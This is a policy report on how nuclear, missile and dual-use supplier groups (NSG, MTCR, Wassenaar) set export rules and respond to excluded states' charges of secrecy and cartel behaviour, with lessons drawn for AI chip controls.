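# How supplier export-control groups answer the states they exclude: nuclear, missile and dual-use controls, and the lessons for AI chips

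## What the supplier groups are and how their controls work

Supplier groups are informal associations of states that agree on common rules for exporting technology with weapons uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear technology, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of industrial and electronic goods. The Australia Group does similar work on chemical and biological materials. Members agree on guidelines, which set out when a government should approve or refuse an export, and on control lists, which describe in technical detail the items that need a licence. No treaty created these groups, and their members' commitments are political rather than legal. Each member writes the commitments into its own law and decides its own licences.

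The groups' rules also affect countries outside them. When a factory in Vietnam orders a listed machine tool from Germany, German officials judge the order by criteria that Vietnam did not help write. Since the 1970s, critics have called the groups secret cartels, and the suppliers have responded by publishing their rules, briefing outsiders and admitting some of them as members. Governments that coordinate export controls on advanced AI chips face the same problem of setting terms for buyers who have no say in them.

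### How the three groups began

Supplier states formed the NSG in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. India had extracted the plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, this showed that existing export controls were not enough. Seven suppliers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting privately in London in 1975, and the group published its guidelines in 1978. It then did very little for more than a decade. It was revived by the discovery that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had used imported dual-use items in a clandestine weapons programme. The 1978 guidelines did not cover such items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The group now has 48 members, according to its own account in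 *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a circular from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The MTCR dates from 1987. The G7 countries had negotiated it in secret since 1983, according to Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. At first the members wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They later extended this aim to missiles and drones that could deliver chemical or biological weapons. Membership grew quickly in the 1990s and stands at 35. India, which joined in 2016, is the only country admitted since 2004.

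The Wassenaar Arrangement grew out of CoCom, an embargo committee of 17 Western and allied states that began restricting sensitive exports to communist countries in 1950, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. CoCom's members closed it in March 1994, after the end of the Cold War had removed its purpose, and kept using its lists while they negotiated a replacement. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) name 33 founding members in 1996, including Russia and several former Soviet allies, and pledge that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members.

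All three groups decide by consensus, so one objection blocks a new member, a new list entry or a change to the guidelines. None has much of a bureaucracy, and only Wassenaar has a secretariat, a small one in Vienna. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the NSG's documents and keeps its records, and the United States runs the group's information-sharing system. The French foreign ministry does the paperwork for the MTCR. This informality can cause problems, as in 2018/19, when no MTCR member volunteered to take the chair and the group went a year without one.

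### What members agree to control

The NSG keeps two lists. Its trigger list covers nuclear material and equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. It is called the trigger list because a sale triggers IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, in the receiving country. Since 1992 the members have also required full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the country's nuclear material and activities, not just its imports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) applies this condition to every state except the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can yield bomb material directly, carries further conditions, including NPT membership.

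The full-scope rule has two exceptions. A member may supply what an existing, safeguarded facility needs to run safely, and it may honour agreements that predate 3 April 1992. Russia invoked both for sales to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and in 2004 China cited an old agreement to justify supplying reactors to Pakistan. Reitmann reports that other members disputed these readings. The NSG has no body that could settle such a dispute.

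The dual-use list covers certain valves, pumps, lasers, machine tools and alloys, most of which go into factories unrelated to nuclear energy. For these items, officials weigh the risk that a particular buyer will misuse them or pass them on. The guidelines do not make full-scope safeguards a fixed condition of export.

The MTCR divides its control list into two categories by danger. Category I contains complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets, and the plants that make them. The MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items. Governments may approve a sale only on rare occasions and with binding assurances from the buyer's government, and they may not approve the export of a production plant. Category II covers less capable systems and a long list of dual-use parts, materials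 and test equipment. Members judge these exports case by case. The presumption of denial also applies to any item, whatever its category, that a buyer intends to use to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

How strictly these categories limit exports depends on how each government interprets them. In July 2020 the United States began treating certain Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which it could do without the other members' consent. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it did so partly to sell more of them.

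Wassenaar is the loosest of the three. Its members control everything on a munitions list and a dual-use list, but its founding text makes the decision to approve a sale "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members' obligations to one another are mostly to share information. Twice a year they report their arms deliveries to non-members and, in aggregate, their refusals of dual-use exports. For goods on the more sensitive parts of the dual-use list, they report each refusal individually within 60 days.

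No list can name everything a weapons programme might buy, so the groups have also adopted catch-all controls, which let a government block the export of an unlisted item when it has reason to suspect how the item will be used. The NSG added its catch-all in 2004. The MTCR guidelines also contain one, and Wassenaar's members adopted a statement on unlisted dual-use goods in 2003.

The groups rely on denial notices to stop a buyer from going from one supplier to the next until one agrees. When a member refuses an export, it tells the others in confidence. Under the MTCR rules, as NTI summarizes them, members also share denials so that none of them gains a commercial advantage from another's restraint. The duties that follow a denial vary by group. An NSG member that receives a request for a dual-use item that another member has already refused must consult that member before approving it.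 A Wassenaar member only has to report such an approval afterwards, and only if the item is on the sensitive lists and the earlier refusal came within the past three years.

### The treaties behind the controls

The NPT requires some controls on nuclear exports. Article III.2, in force since 1970, forbids every party to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The article is usually read as requiring safeguards only on the nuclear material connected with the sale, and it does not mention dual-use goods. The NSG goes further on both points, requiring safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear material ("full-scope" safeguards) and controlling dual-use goods. A committee of the NPT's 1990 review conference had already recommended the full-scope condition, and the parties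 endorsed it in 1995.

Article IV, by contrast, affirms the right of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Under the NSG's trigger-list guidelines, which acknowledge the article, suppliers should facilitate access to nuclear material for peaceful uses. When a supplier refuses a state that has accepted safeguards, the state will naturally cite Article IV, and the supplier will cite the treaty's purpose of preventing the spread of weapons.

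United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state, whether or not it belongs to a supplier group, to establish and enforce domestic controls, including export controls, against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. It does not require states to use any group's control list, but many do. To avoid drafting their own lists, they often copy the European Union's dual-use regulation, which combines the lists of all the major groups.

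The MTCR and Wassenaar have no equivalent of the NPT. Brockmann and colleagues point out that no treaty establishes a norm against the spread of missiles or gives the MTCR a mandate. MTCR members initiated the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 and then opened its negotiation to all states, but the code is voluntary. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers conventional weapons but not dual-use goods, and it came 17 years after Wassenaar started work. So while a nuclear supplier can usually answer a complaint by pointing to a bargain that the complaining state has signed, a missile or electronics supplier cannot.

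### One licence application

Suppose states A and B are members of the NSG and state C belongs to no supplier group. A company in C orders 200 frequency inverters from a firm in A. A frequency inverter sets a motor's speed by converting electricity to a chosen frequency. Inverters are common in factories, but gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, also need them because their rotors must spin very fast and steadily.

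The firm first checks the list. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), entry 3.A.1 covers inverters that combine a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2%. Forty volt-amperes is very little power, so in practice frequency and precision determine which inverters are covered. The firm's model runs at up to 1,000 hertz with 0.1% control and therefore needs a licence. A 400-hertz model would need one only if the catch-all applied. The firm could not avoid the entry by shipping a drive that software holds at 590 hertz and sending a program to unlock it later, because the list also covers the program.

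The exporter then applies to A's licensing office. The application includes the buyer's statement of what the inverters are for and where they will run, and an assurance that they will not be used for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded nuclear activity. If C does not follow the guidelines, A should also obtain a promise that nobody will re-export the goods without A's consent. Officials then ask whether C is in the NPT and has safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work, whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing, whether C's export controls would prevent the goods from being diverted, and whether the order makes sense. This order does not make sense, because the buyer says it services machine tools but has only about a dozen in its workshop, so A refuses the licence. Other members do not vote on the decision, and the NSG could not have overruled A if it had granted the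 licence.

A then sends a denial notice to the other members through the NSG's secure system. The notice probably resembles Wassenaar's public template for sensitive items, which includes the item's number on the list, the quantity, the names and addresses of the consignee and end-user, the stated use and the reason for refusal. Two months later the buyer approaches a firm in B. Officials there find the notice and consult A. They may still approve the sale, but they will know about A's refusal when they decide.

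C's government can read the list entry and all the criteria, since the NSG publishes them, and it may hear from the company that the sale fell through. Unless A tells it more, it will not see the notice or learn the reason for it or what A and B told each other. The IAEA does not see the notices either. Reitmann writes that the agency has long wanted them but that members have failed to agree, some because they worry about commercially sensitive information.

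The notice can still harm C. The NSG's trigger-list guidelines call for restraint in sensitive nuclear exports, especially to a state with entities on its territory that are under active denial notices from more than one member. If B also refused, C would be in that position. C's government can look up the rule but cannot find out from the NSG whether it now applies to C.

### The states outside

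Some non-members are adherents, which means they formally declare that they will follow a group's rules but do not gain a vote. To adhere to the NSG's rules, a state only has to write to the head of the IAEA. Nobody verifies the declaration, and it brings "no rights or privileges", though it counts in a later application for membership. The MTCR set up a formal procedure for adherence in 2014, and by 2022 only Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan had used it. Many more states, including some of the world's largest shipping hubs, apply the groups' control lists without declaring anything.

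Other outsiders have applied and failed, so an adherent may be a state that would rather be a member. China sought to join the MTCR in 2004, but the United States and other members opposed it, citing its weak controls on missile exports. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for years. Russia has refused every applicant from the European Union or NATO since Bulgaria's admission in 2004, which has kept out at least nine EU states, presumably including Estonia and Latvia.

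Other states do not want to join. Brockmann and colleagues put Iran and North Korea in this group for the MTCR. Both are also targets of the controls, in that the suppliers are trying to keep technology from their weapons programmes, and Security Council resolutions separately prohibit supplying North Korea with any NSG-listed item. But a state can decline to join without being a target, and most non-members are neither hostile nor under suspicion. The NSG states that almost all its members' refusals to supply have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, though outsiders cannot check this against the denial notices.

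A state can also belong to one group but not another. China belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar, and the MTCR rejected its application. India belongs to the MTCR and Wassenaar but not to the NSG, though NSG members exempted it from the full-scope safeguards condition in 2008.

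## The charge: secret cartels that make rules for others

Economists define a cartel as a set of sellers who jointly restrict supply or divide a market for gain. Critics of the supplier groups usually mean something looser, a closed club that withholds technology, though some allege a commercial motive too. France feared a suppliers' cartel as early as 1975, when the London talks opened, and a Pakistani paper of 1997 called the MTCR a cartel of industrialised countries. Pakistan used the word again in 2022, after the UN Secretary-General had asked every government for its views on export controls and access to peaceful technology. Thirty-two governments and the European Union replied, and the United Nations published their replies in *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022).

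The critics make four complaints, often without distinguishing them: the groups make rules without including the states those rules affect, deliberate in secret, withhold technology that poor countries need, and preserve an unequal distribution of military power. Each complaint rests on different evidence and comes from different states.

### Rules without a vote

Pakistan bases its version of this complaint on the treaties. A state that joins the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention gives up a weapon in return for promised access to the peaceful uses of the same technology. But only the chemical convention specifies the items that states must control, so the suppliers draw up the lists for nuclear and biological goods. A treaty member outside the supplier groups therefore carries all the obligations of the treaty, while a few technology holders decide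 outside the treaty how much of the promised access it will get.

Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which belong to the NPT but not to the NSG, object in particular to conditions that suppliers have added. Saudi Arabia wants suppliers to provide nuclear technology without conditions beyond those in the treaty. Egypt opposes making cooperation depend on an additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards. The protocol supports the critics' case better than full-scope safeguards do, because the NPT's parties themselves endorsed full-scope safeguards in 1995.

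The Non-Aligned Movement, about 120 mostly developing states, has made this complaint the longest. The movement and Iran have raised it at the NPT's review conferences, where every party to the treaty can take part, whether or not it belongs to the NSG. According to China's submission to the United Nations, the movement has also objected to "undue restrictions" in the outcome document of every summit since Durban in 1998. China wants exporters, importers and users to negotiate controls together.

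All this accurately describes how the groups work. The suppliers do not deny that non-members lack a vote, but they dispute that a government needs a buyer's consent to regulate its own exports.

### Secrecy

Egypt says in its submission that the groups generally lack transparency and political impartiality. Cuba wants control arrangements to be transparent and open to every state. China concedes that the groups brief outsiders but says this has not fully solved the problem. The control lists are already public, but China also wants a group to explain its reasons and seek other states' views when it tightens controls on an item.

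Pakistan alleges that countries and groups keep lists, some of them unannounced, of states and companies whose license applications they refuse by default. It says an applicant on such a list fails even if it offers assurances about the end use and agrees to inspections after delivery. Pakistan names no list and no refused shipment, so the allegation is weak as it stands, and it is difficult to prove because denial notices are confidential. Pakistan proposes a UN mechanism to review refusals of technology that a country needs for its development. Such a body would probably have to see the denial notices, which the suppliers have not agreed to show even to the IAEA.

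### Technology for development

Critics can cite Article IV of the NPT and similar articles in the biological and chemical weapons conventions to argue for access to technology. Pakistan argues that suppliers break the spirit of these articles when they refuse to export basic dual-use goods used in health, safety and education. It blames the abuse of catch-all controls in particular. Malaysia calls on developed countries to remove discriminatory restrictions that conflict with the treaties. Cambodia, which co-sponsored China's 2021 resolution on the subject, complains that it has become harder to move materials and technology to developing countries.

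The detailed cases come from Cuba and Syria. Cuba puts the cost to its health sector at $198.3 million between April and December 2020. It says regular suppliers, two of them German, stopped shipping laboratory materials that year, and that it could not obtain 32 pieces of equipment and supplies for making and testing its COVID-19 vaccines. Cuba adds that even the IAEA's secretariat struggles to buy scientific equipment for approved projects in the country. Syria lists cobalt-60 sources for cancer treatment, spare parts for radiotherapy machines, and parts for the cyclotrons that make radioactive medicines.

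If these accounts are right, the harm is serious, but the supplier groups did not cause it. Cuba blames the United States embargo, which covers foreign goods with more than 10% American content. Syria blames unilateral sanctions and says banks and shippers are too nervous to use the humanitarian exemptions. Both sets of restrictions would remain in force without the NSG.

Later critics have relied on these cases. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) cites the submissions as proof, with "many specific examples", that undue restrictions have long existed, but those examples are mostly about embargoes and sanctions. The paper is more persuasive when it answers an American defence, that export controls apply to 1% or less of world trade and that officials refuse only a small share of applications.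 China replies that this 1% consists of the most advanced equipment, which poor countries need to catch up. That is a fair point, because a share of trade by value is a poor measure of what the missing goods would have made possible. China also asserts that most of the refused applications come from developing countries, but gives no figures.

### Frozen military inequality

Critics such as the Indian strategists K. Subrahmanyam (1993) and Brahma Chellaney (1994) saw export controls as a way for powerful states to stay ahead. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, in exchange for a promise in Article VI to negotiate disarmament. If they do not disarm, every control that slows other states prolongs the five states' advantage. In 2022, Saudi Arabia paired its demand for unconditional access to nuclear technology with a reminder of Article VI.

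The missile rules are easier to attack on this ground than the nuclear ones. The United States describes the MTCR as covering delivery systems "other than manned aircraft". A rich state can therefore buy fighter-bombers outside the MTCR's controls, while a poorer state that wants missiles because it cannot afford an air force faces controls on the parts. The poorer state never accepted this inequality by treaty.

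Some critics also allege economic motives, a charge closer to what economists mean by a cartel. In its submission, Russia accuses certain countries of using controls to preserve their technological lead, stifle competitors and exclude them from the market. Pakistan says that refusals have more to do with politics and commerce than with proliferation. Neither country offers evidence of sellers dividing a market or keeping prices high.

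India's position changed once the supplier groups began to admit it. Its governments had long attacked the controls as discriminatory. In 2008 the NSG exempted India from its safeguards condition, and India later joined the MTCR, Wassenaar and the Australia Group. It now wants a seat in the NSG, and it sent no submission for the Secretary-General's 2022 report. Exclusion seems to have been a large part of India's grievance. The 2008 exemption also gave Pakistan a stronger case against the suppliers. In its submission, Pakistan called the exemption a glaring double standard and argued that imported fuel has freed all of India's domestic uranium for weapons.

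### China's resolutions at the General Assembly

Since 2021 China has taken these complaints to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states. The first, resolution 76/234, passed on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It urged states to promote cooperation on peaceful technology and to drop restrictions incompatible with their obligations. It also commissioned the Secretary-General's report and asked governments to identify "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries.

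In resolution 77/96 of December 2022, the UN General Assembly repeated the appeal for concrete measures and encouraged further dialogue. The 2024 version, resolution 79/80, went further in some places, suggesting "guiding principles" as a possible next step. It also expressed concern about unilateral coercive measures that violate international law, and about attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements.

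Elsewhere, the text became milder. According to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the earlier resolutions called for control arrangements to place no restrictions on peaceful technology that developing countries need. The 2024 text rules out only "undue" restrictions and calls for the arrangements to be transparent and inclusive "in line with their respective mandates". A supplier could accept most of that wording and still refuse the same licences.

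Resolution 79/80, from 2024, names no supplier group, creates no body to supervise one, and adopts none of the further proposals its backers had made in their submissions. China had proposed exploring a universal regime under the General Assembly that would host talks on export-control rules and lists for all states. Pakistan had wanted an open-ended working group, UN guidelines to replace the suppliers' own, and an end to arbitrary blacklists and waivers.

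Britain responded to the 2021 vote by pointing out that most countries had either opposed the resolution or abstained. This was true of those voting, by 85 to 78, but it no longer held by 2022, when the reported count was 94 to 53 with 28 abstentions. In 2024 the count was 105 to 53 with 24 abstentions. On these figures, the resolution gained 27 supporters in three years while the number of opponents stayed the same. Abstentions fell by only eight, so in net terms most of the new support came from states that had not voted in 2021. The opponents, among them Australia, do not seem to have been persuaded.

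The Assembly voted again in 2026. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a new draft on 31 October, Beijing time. The draft again urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wan and Cao (2026) quote the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that it had again passed with a high vote, but they give no count.

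Guo tied the resolution to artificial intelligence, saying that AI and other new technologies were developing fast while the gap between rich and poor countries widened. He condemned the misuse of export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". In its 2022 submission, China had already accused certain states of blocking normal transfers in fields including AI and semiconductors, and of trying to turn the existing groups into a new CoCom. So the resolutions are also, and perhaps mainly, a protest against American chip controls, which no supplier group ordered.

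Some developing countries do not share China's view. The Philippines told the United Nations that it does not regard the groups as unduly restrictive. It bases its control list on theirs and was considering applying to join one of them, partly to attract high-technology investment. Mexico, which belongs to the NSG, Wassenaar and the Australia Group, says the groups make trade more secure by giving certainty about where goods come from and how buyers will use them.

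### The critics' own interests

Several of the loudest critics have weak grounds for complaint. Russia belongs to all three groups and can block any change to their lists. It wrote its submission in May 2022, about ten weeks after its invasion of Ukraine brought heavy Western sanctions. The submission is mostly about sanctions and contains little criticism of the groups. In it, Russia defends export controls, properly used, as a permissive tool.

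China belongs to the NSG and promises to uphold it, tried to join the MTCR, and runs its own export controls. Its 2024 working paper affirms every state's sovereign right to control dual-use goods, which is also the suppliers' main argument. Without naming any country, the Philippines made the awkward comparison with China's own controls when it urged exporters of rare earth metals, a trade that China dominates, not to use them as a geopolitical bargaining chip.

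Pakistan appeals to the balance of rights and obligations in the NPT, but it never signed the treaty and so has no rights under Article IV. In its submission supporting the same resolution, Saudi Arabia calls on all states outside the treaty to join it as non-nuclear states, which would require Pakistan to disarm.

These interests weaken the complaint about military power the most. China and Russia are two of the five nuclear states that the NPT recognises, so they benefit from the inequality that the critics describe. The complaint is more credible from Egypt or Saudi Arabia, which have no nuclear weapons. The strength of the complaint about access depends on what suppliers have refused and why, regardless of who makes it, and lists of goods held up by embargoes cannot settle that.

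The other two complaints are stronger. As an NSG member, China can see the group's denial notices and join its debates, but Egypt and Malaysia cannot, and neither has a vote on rules that affect what it can buy. Malaysia says states should open their nuclear, chemical and biological programmes to full monitoring, so it is not asking for access without scrutiny. Even the Philippines, which defends the groups, wants them to become more inclusive, especially by sharing information that would help outsiders run their own controls.

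## The suppliers' defence and the case for reform from within

The suppliers' main reply to the cartel charge is that the groups neither grant nor refuse licences. The NSG makes this argument in a description of itself that the IAEA first circulated to its member states in 1997 and reissued in May 2026. The NSG adds that its members must give the same assurances as everyone else, that closed meetings make agreement possible, and that states outside the group can use its published lists.

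### The suppliers' defence

According to the NSG, the group has no mechanism for limiting supply, and every state has the right to make licensing decisions in any field of trade. It also points out that Article III.2 of the NPT, which requires safeguards on nuclear exports, places the duty on "each State Party", so governments have to carry it out individually.

This answers most of the economists' version of the charge, because the NSG sets no quotas or prices and assigns no customers. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that excluded states have no vote on the rules. Firms in a price-fixing cartel also sign their own contracts, on terms they agreed beforehand. NSG members agree terms beforehand too, and they have undertaken to consult before approving a dual-use export that another member has refused. Their terms differ from a cartel's because a buyer can usually meet them by accepting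 inspections, and a supplier that insists on inspections is more likely to lose the sale than to get a better price.

Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) are also customers. They lack a complete nuclear fuel cycle, so they import a great deal, and the group's conditions apply to those imports. If Mexico, a member, buys reactor equipment from France, the Mexican government must promise peaceful use and protect the goods against theft, just as a non-member would. The NSG uses this point in its list of frequently asked questions to deny that its guidelines discriminate. A group of sellers that wanted to exploit buyers would be unlikely to recruit so many of them.

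Suppliers do not treat all buyers identically. The five recognised nuclear powers, all of them members, are exempt from the full-scope safeguards condition. That exemption follows the NPT's division of states, not membership of the group. Membership can still help a buyer in practice. Brockmann and colleagues note that the MTCR guidelines give members no preference, but that many governments consider membership when judging licence applications. Indian policymakers seem to have expected better access to missile technology when they applied to join.

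The NSG defends its secrecy by arguing that members speak frankly in private, which makes consensus easier to reach. The group publishes its decisions on its website or, if they change the guidelines, through the IAEA. It concedes that outsiders took no part in writing the guidelines and so suspect it of withholding technology or imposing requirements on them. It says its members "understand the reasons for these concerns" but insist that their aim has always been to prevent proliferation while helping peaceful trade.

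The case for confidentiality is strong where members exchange intelligence. According to Brockmann and colleagues, governments at the MTCR's information-exchange meetings brief one another on other countries' missile programmes, sometimes using highly classified material. No government would do that in front of the countries concerned. That argument seems weaker for the date of a meeting, or for the reasons behind a decision that members have already announced.

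The NSG also calls its guidelines "a public good". Economists use the term for something that anyone can use without leaving less for others, and a published control list fits that definition. The NSG's lists take expert work to produce and maintain. Its specialists reviewed both lists between 2010 and 2013 and agreed 54 amendments, and a standing group of technical experts now advises on further changes. A small state can copy the lists for free. The NPT's parties, most of which do not belong to the NSG, recommended at their 2010 review conference that states draw on "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" in writing their own controls.

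The list helps Vietnam write its export law, but German officials also consult it before they sell to Vietnam. The critics object to that second use, and the help with drafting laws does not make up for it.

### What Resolution 1540 added

The public-good argument became much stronger in 2004, when the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. In the 1990s, a developing country could reject export controls altogether as a tool of rich countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, more governments worried about terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction. The resolution legally required even governments that had seen themselves only as targets of export controls to have their own, and they could use lists the supplier groups had already drawn up.

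Brockmann and colleagues think this gave the groups legitimacy they had lacked, and the MTCR needed it most because it has no treaty behind it. The United States and the European Union ran training programmes for other countries' export-control officials, some explicitly in support of the resolution. Many of the countries they trained adopted the EU's combined list. Opposition softened in the same period. China opened talks with the MTCR about joining, and some Pakistani officials said their country already followed many of its guidelines.

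It is hard to tell how much of this the resolution caused. China changed its position after American pressure and sanctions over its missile sales to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria, and India had its own reasons for wanting to join. Brockmann and colleagues write that the growth in international agreement on export controls later slowed or reversed as Washington expanded its controls on exports to China.

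The resolution also supports the suppliers' case less than they might like, because it lets each state choose its own control list and conditions of supply. A state could write a list that leaves out half of what the NSG controls and still argue that it met the resolution's standard of "appropriate effective" controls. The NSG claims only that applying its guidelines "helps governments" meet their obligations. The resolution also offers little support for Wassenaar, since it does not cover conventional arms.

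Most of the states that Resolution 1540 binds had no vote on it, because the Security Council has only 15 members. This further weakens the resolution as an answer to the complaint about rules without a vote.

### Reitmann's proposals for the NSG

Some of the suppliers' sympathisers think the defence is sound but that the groups present it badly and keep too much to themselves. Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the ‘London Club’*, accepts that the NSG should stay closed to most outsiders. Each new member makes consensus harder, and most non-members are small countries that export nothing on the list and have neither the resources for membership nor any interest in it. They matter because goods pass through them. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly used more than 30 shipping points to supply the weapons programmes of Libya and North Korea. Reitmann therefore wants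 such states to adhere to the guidelines, but thinks they are less likely to do so while they see the NSG as a closed club of industrialised countries.

Reitmann made six proposals, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has clearly carried out one of them, a public list of adherents. The IAEA publishes each declaration separately, and Reitmann found that searches of its archive gave incomplete results. The group's *Adherence* page now names six states that have declared adherence: Israel in 2004; India, Pakistan and Namibia in 2016; Jordan in 2017; and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. The page had no such list in April 2024, so the group seems to have added it after Reitmann wrote.

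Reitmann hoped that a hesitant government would use the list to find others like itself and ask about their experience. The list may not help much with this, because three of the six states on it are the nuclear-armed states that never joined the NPT, and a small transit country would learn more from Namibia or Jordan. The list also shows no declaration since January 2022. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2025) nevertheless welcomed "the increasing adherence of States" at its plenary in Cape Town, perhaps meaning the larger number that follow the guidelines without declaring it.

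Progress on clearer written materials has been mixed. Reitmann complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's account of itself ran to 12 pages of "big paragraphs and clunky language" and buried its answers to critics. The 2026 edition runs to 13 pages, keeps the long chronology, and does not address outsiders' concerns until paragraph 51 of 68. Argentina's ambassador told the NPT's review conference, in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), that the update was meant to reflect recent activities. At a side event there, the group showed 11 slides that made the same case briefly and clearly.

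Reitmann also wanted the chair to hold more events for outsiders, especially where their officials already gather, and to let them hear from states that follow the guidelines. The side event did this, as did a 2025 seminar in Cape Town where African governments shared their experience of applying the guidelines or preparing to. The chair has a formal mandate to tell adherents about changes to the guidelines and lists, but states still get little help with adherence itself. Reitmann had asked for a template for the letter to the IAEA and an account of the laws a state might have to change, and the adherence page offers neither.

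His last two proposals would let outsiders follow the group's work as it happened. One was to publish each plenary's agenda and the statements governments prepare for it, while keeping the discussion private. There is little sign that the group has done this, but a member can publish its own statement without asking the others. South Africa did so as host in 2025. In *Nuclear Suppliers Group Plenary meeting*, its foreign minister, Lamola, expressed support for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which none of the five recognised nuclear powers has joined. This bears out Reitmann's prediction that published statements would show how much members differ.

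The other was to announce when the group's committees meet, so that outsiders could send comments to member governments in time to influence their proposals. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's website, the main policy committee meets three times a year and the technical experts meet twice, but the site apparently does not give the dates. In June 2026 its *Chair's Corner*, the page about the current chair, contained a greeting and the words "More information soon."

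Reitmann expected resistance, especially from China and Russia, and reported that a handful of states had blocked earlier proposals without giving good reasons. If he is right about China, it has been resisting the same openness in the NSG that it demands at the United Nations. Outsiders cannot check this, because the meetings are confidential.

### SIPRI's proposals for the MTCR

In 2022, in their long study and a shorter SIPRI brief, Brockmann and colleagues pointed out that the MTCR was the only one of the export-control groups that published no advice on good practice. They urged it to write more of it and to share it at least with adherents, and preferably with everyone. Some of what the members have already written should probably stay private. For example, their handbook for licensing and customs officers lists the signs of a suspicious application, which could help smugglers avoid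 detection.

Brockmann and colleagues also wanted the MTCR to report its work more fully. It had issued one newsletter, in September 2020, and its annual public statements had barely changed in ten years. They suggested a regular newsletter on the technical subjects under discussion, and annual statements that recorded disagreements among members. They also proposed that members assess each applicant against their informal criteria and say more in public about its progress.

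The paper recommended regular contact with adherents and better benefits for them. Some governments saw adherence as second-class membership and feared that it might become permanent, while officials in many countries did not know what it offered. Adherence offered more than the NSG's version did. An adherent could attend technical briefings, explain its own export controls and propose changes to the control list. But the briefings depended on how interested each year's chair was, so the paper proposed holding them annually.

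Beyond openness, they suggested that members consider majority voting on a few matters, such as the choice of chair and the chair's mandate for outreach. In some circumstances, members might also add an item to the control list for a fixed period, and any government that objected could ignore it. They also called for a new effort through the United Nations to negotiate an agreement on missile proliferation, which would give the MTCR the kind of legal basis that the NPT gives the NSG. States outside the MTCR would then help write the norm, but members would still decide which items to control.

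### Five things an outsider can be given

Together with the critics' demands, these proposals suggest five things that a supplier group could give a state outside it. The order is this report's own and runs from the least to the most control that members would give up.

- Information: the rules, the names of adherents, advice on applying the lists, and the dates of meetings. Publishing these leaves every decision where it was. The NSG already provides most of them, including five documents on good practice.
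- Reasons: why members added an item to a list, or why they have not admitted an applicant. The NSG gives some reasons of the first kind. It explains, for instance, that in 2025 it adjusted its entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it through a turbine, to match the temperatures at which they actually run. In general, it says, members ask whether weapons programmes have sought an item and whether controlling it would be feasible and useful.
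- Consultation before decisions: a chance to comment while members can still change their minds. The right of MTCR adherents to propose list changes is a modest example. Reitmann's request for meeting dates would make comments possible, but it would not oblige anyone to read them.
- A route to entry: conditions that a state can meet in order to become a member. The NSG publishes factors that members should consider, but meeting them guarantees nothing. Its own texts also differ on one of them. The website states that an applicant must already have adhered to the guidelines, whereas the 2026 IAEA circular treats earlier adherence as something that members will take into account.
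- Review of a refusal: a second look at a rejected export by someone other than the government that rejected it. Neither Reitmann nor SIPRI proposes this. It comes from Pakistan, which wants a UN mechanism to do it.

The order of the last two could be reversed, because under the consensus rule a new member gains a veto over every future decision. That may be a bigger concession for existing members than letting an outside body examine a few refusals.

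### Where the positions part

Suppliers and reformers have a fairly small disagreement, mainly about timing. The suppliers announce decisions after making them, while the reformers want outsiders to know earlier what the members are discussing and what each of them thinks. Reitmann argues that willing members could carry out several of his proposals without the others' consent, and that the rest might follow if influential governments took the lead.

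The gap between the reformers and the critics is wider. Pakistan and China want outsiders to have a say in refusals, rules and lists, whereas Reitmann and SIPRI leave licences to national governments and the lists to the members. SIPRI's missile agreement comes closest to the critics' position, because states outside the MTCR could help negotiate it.

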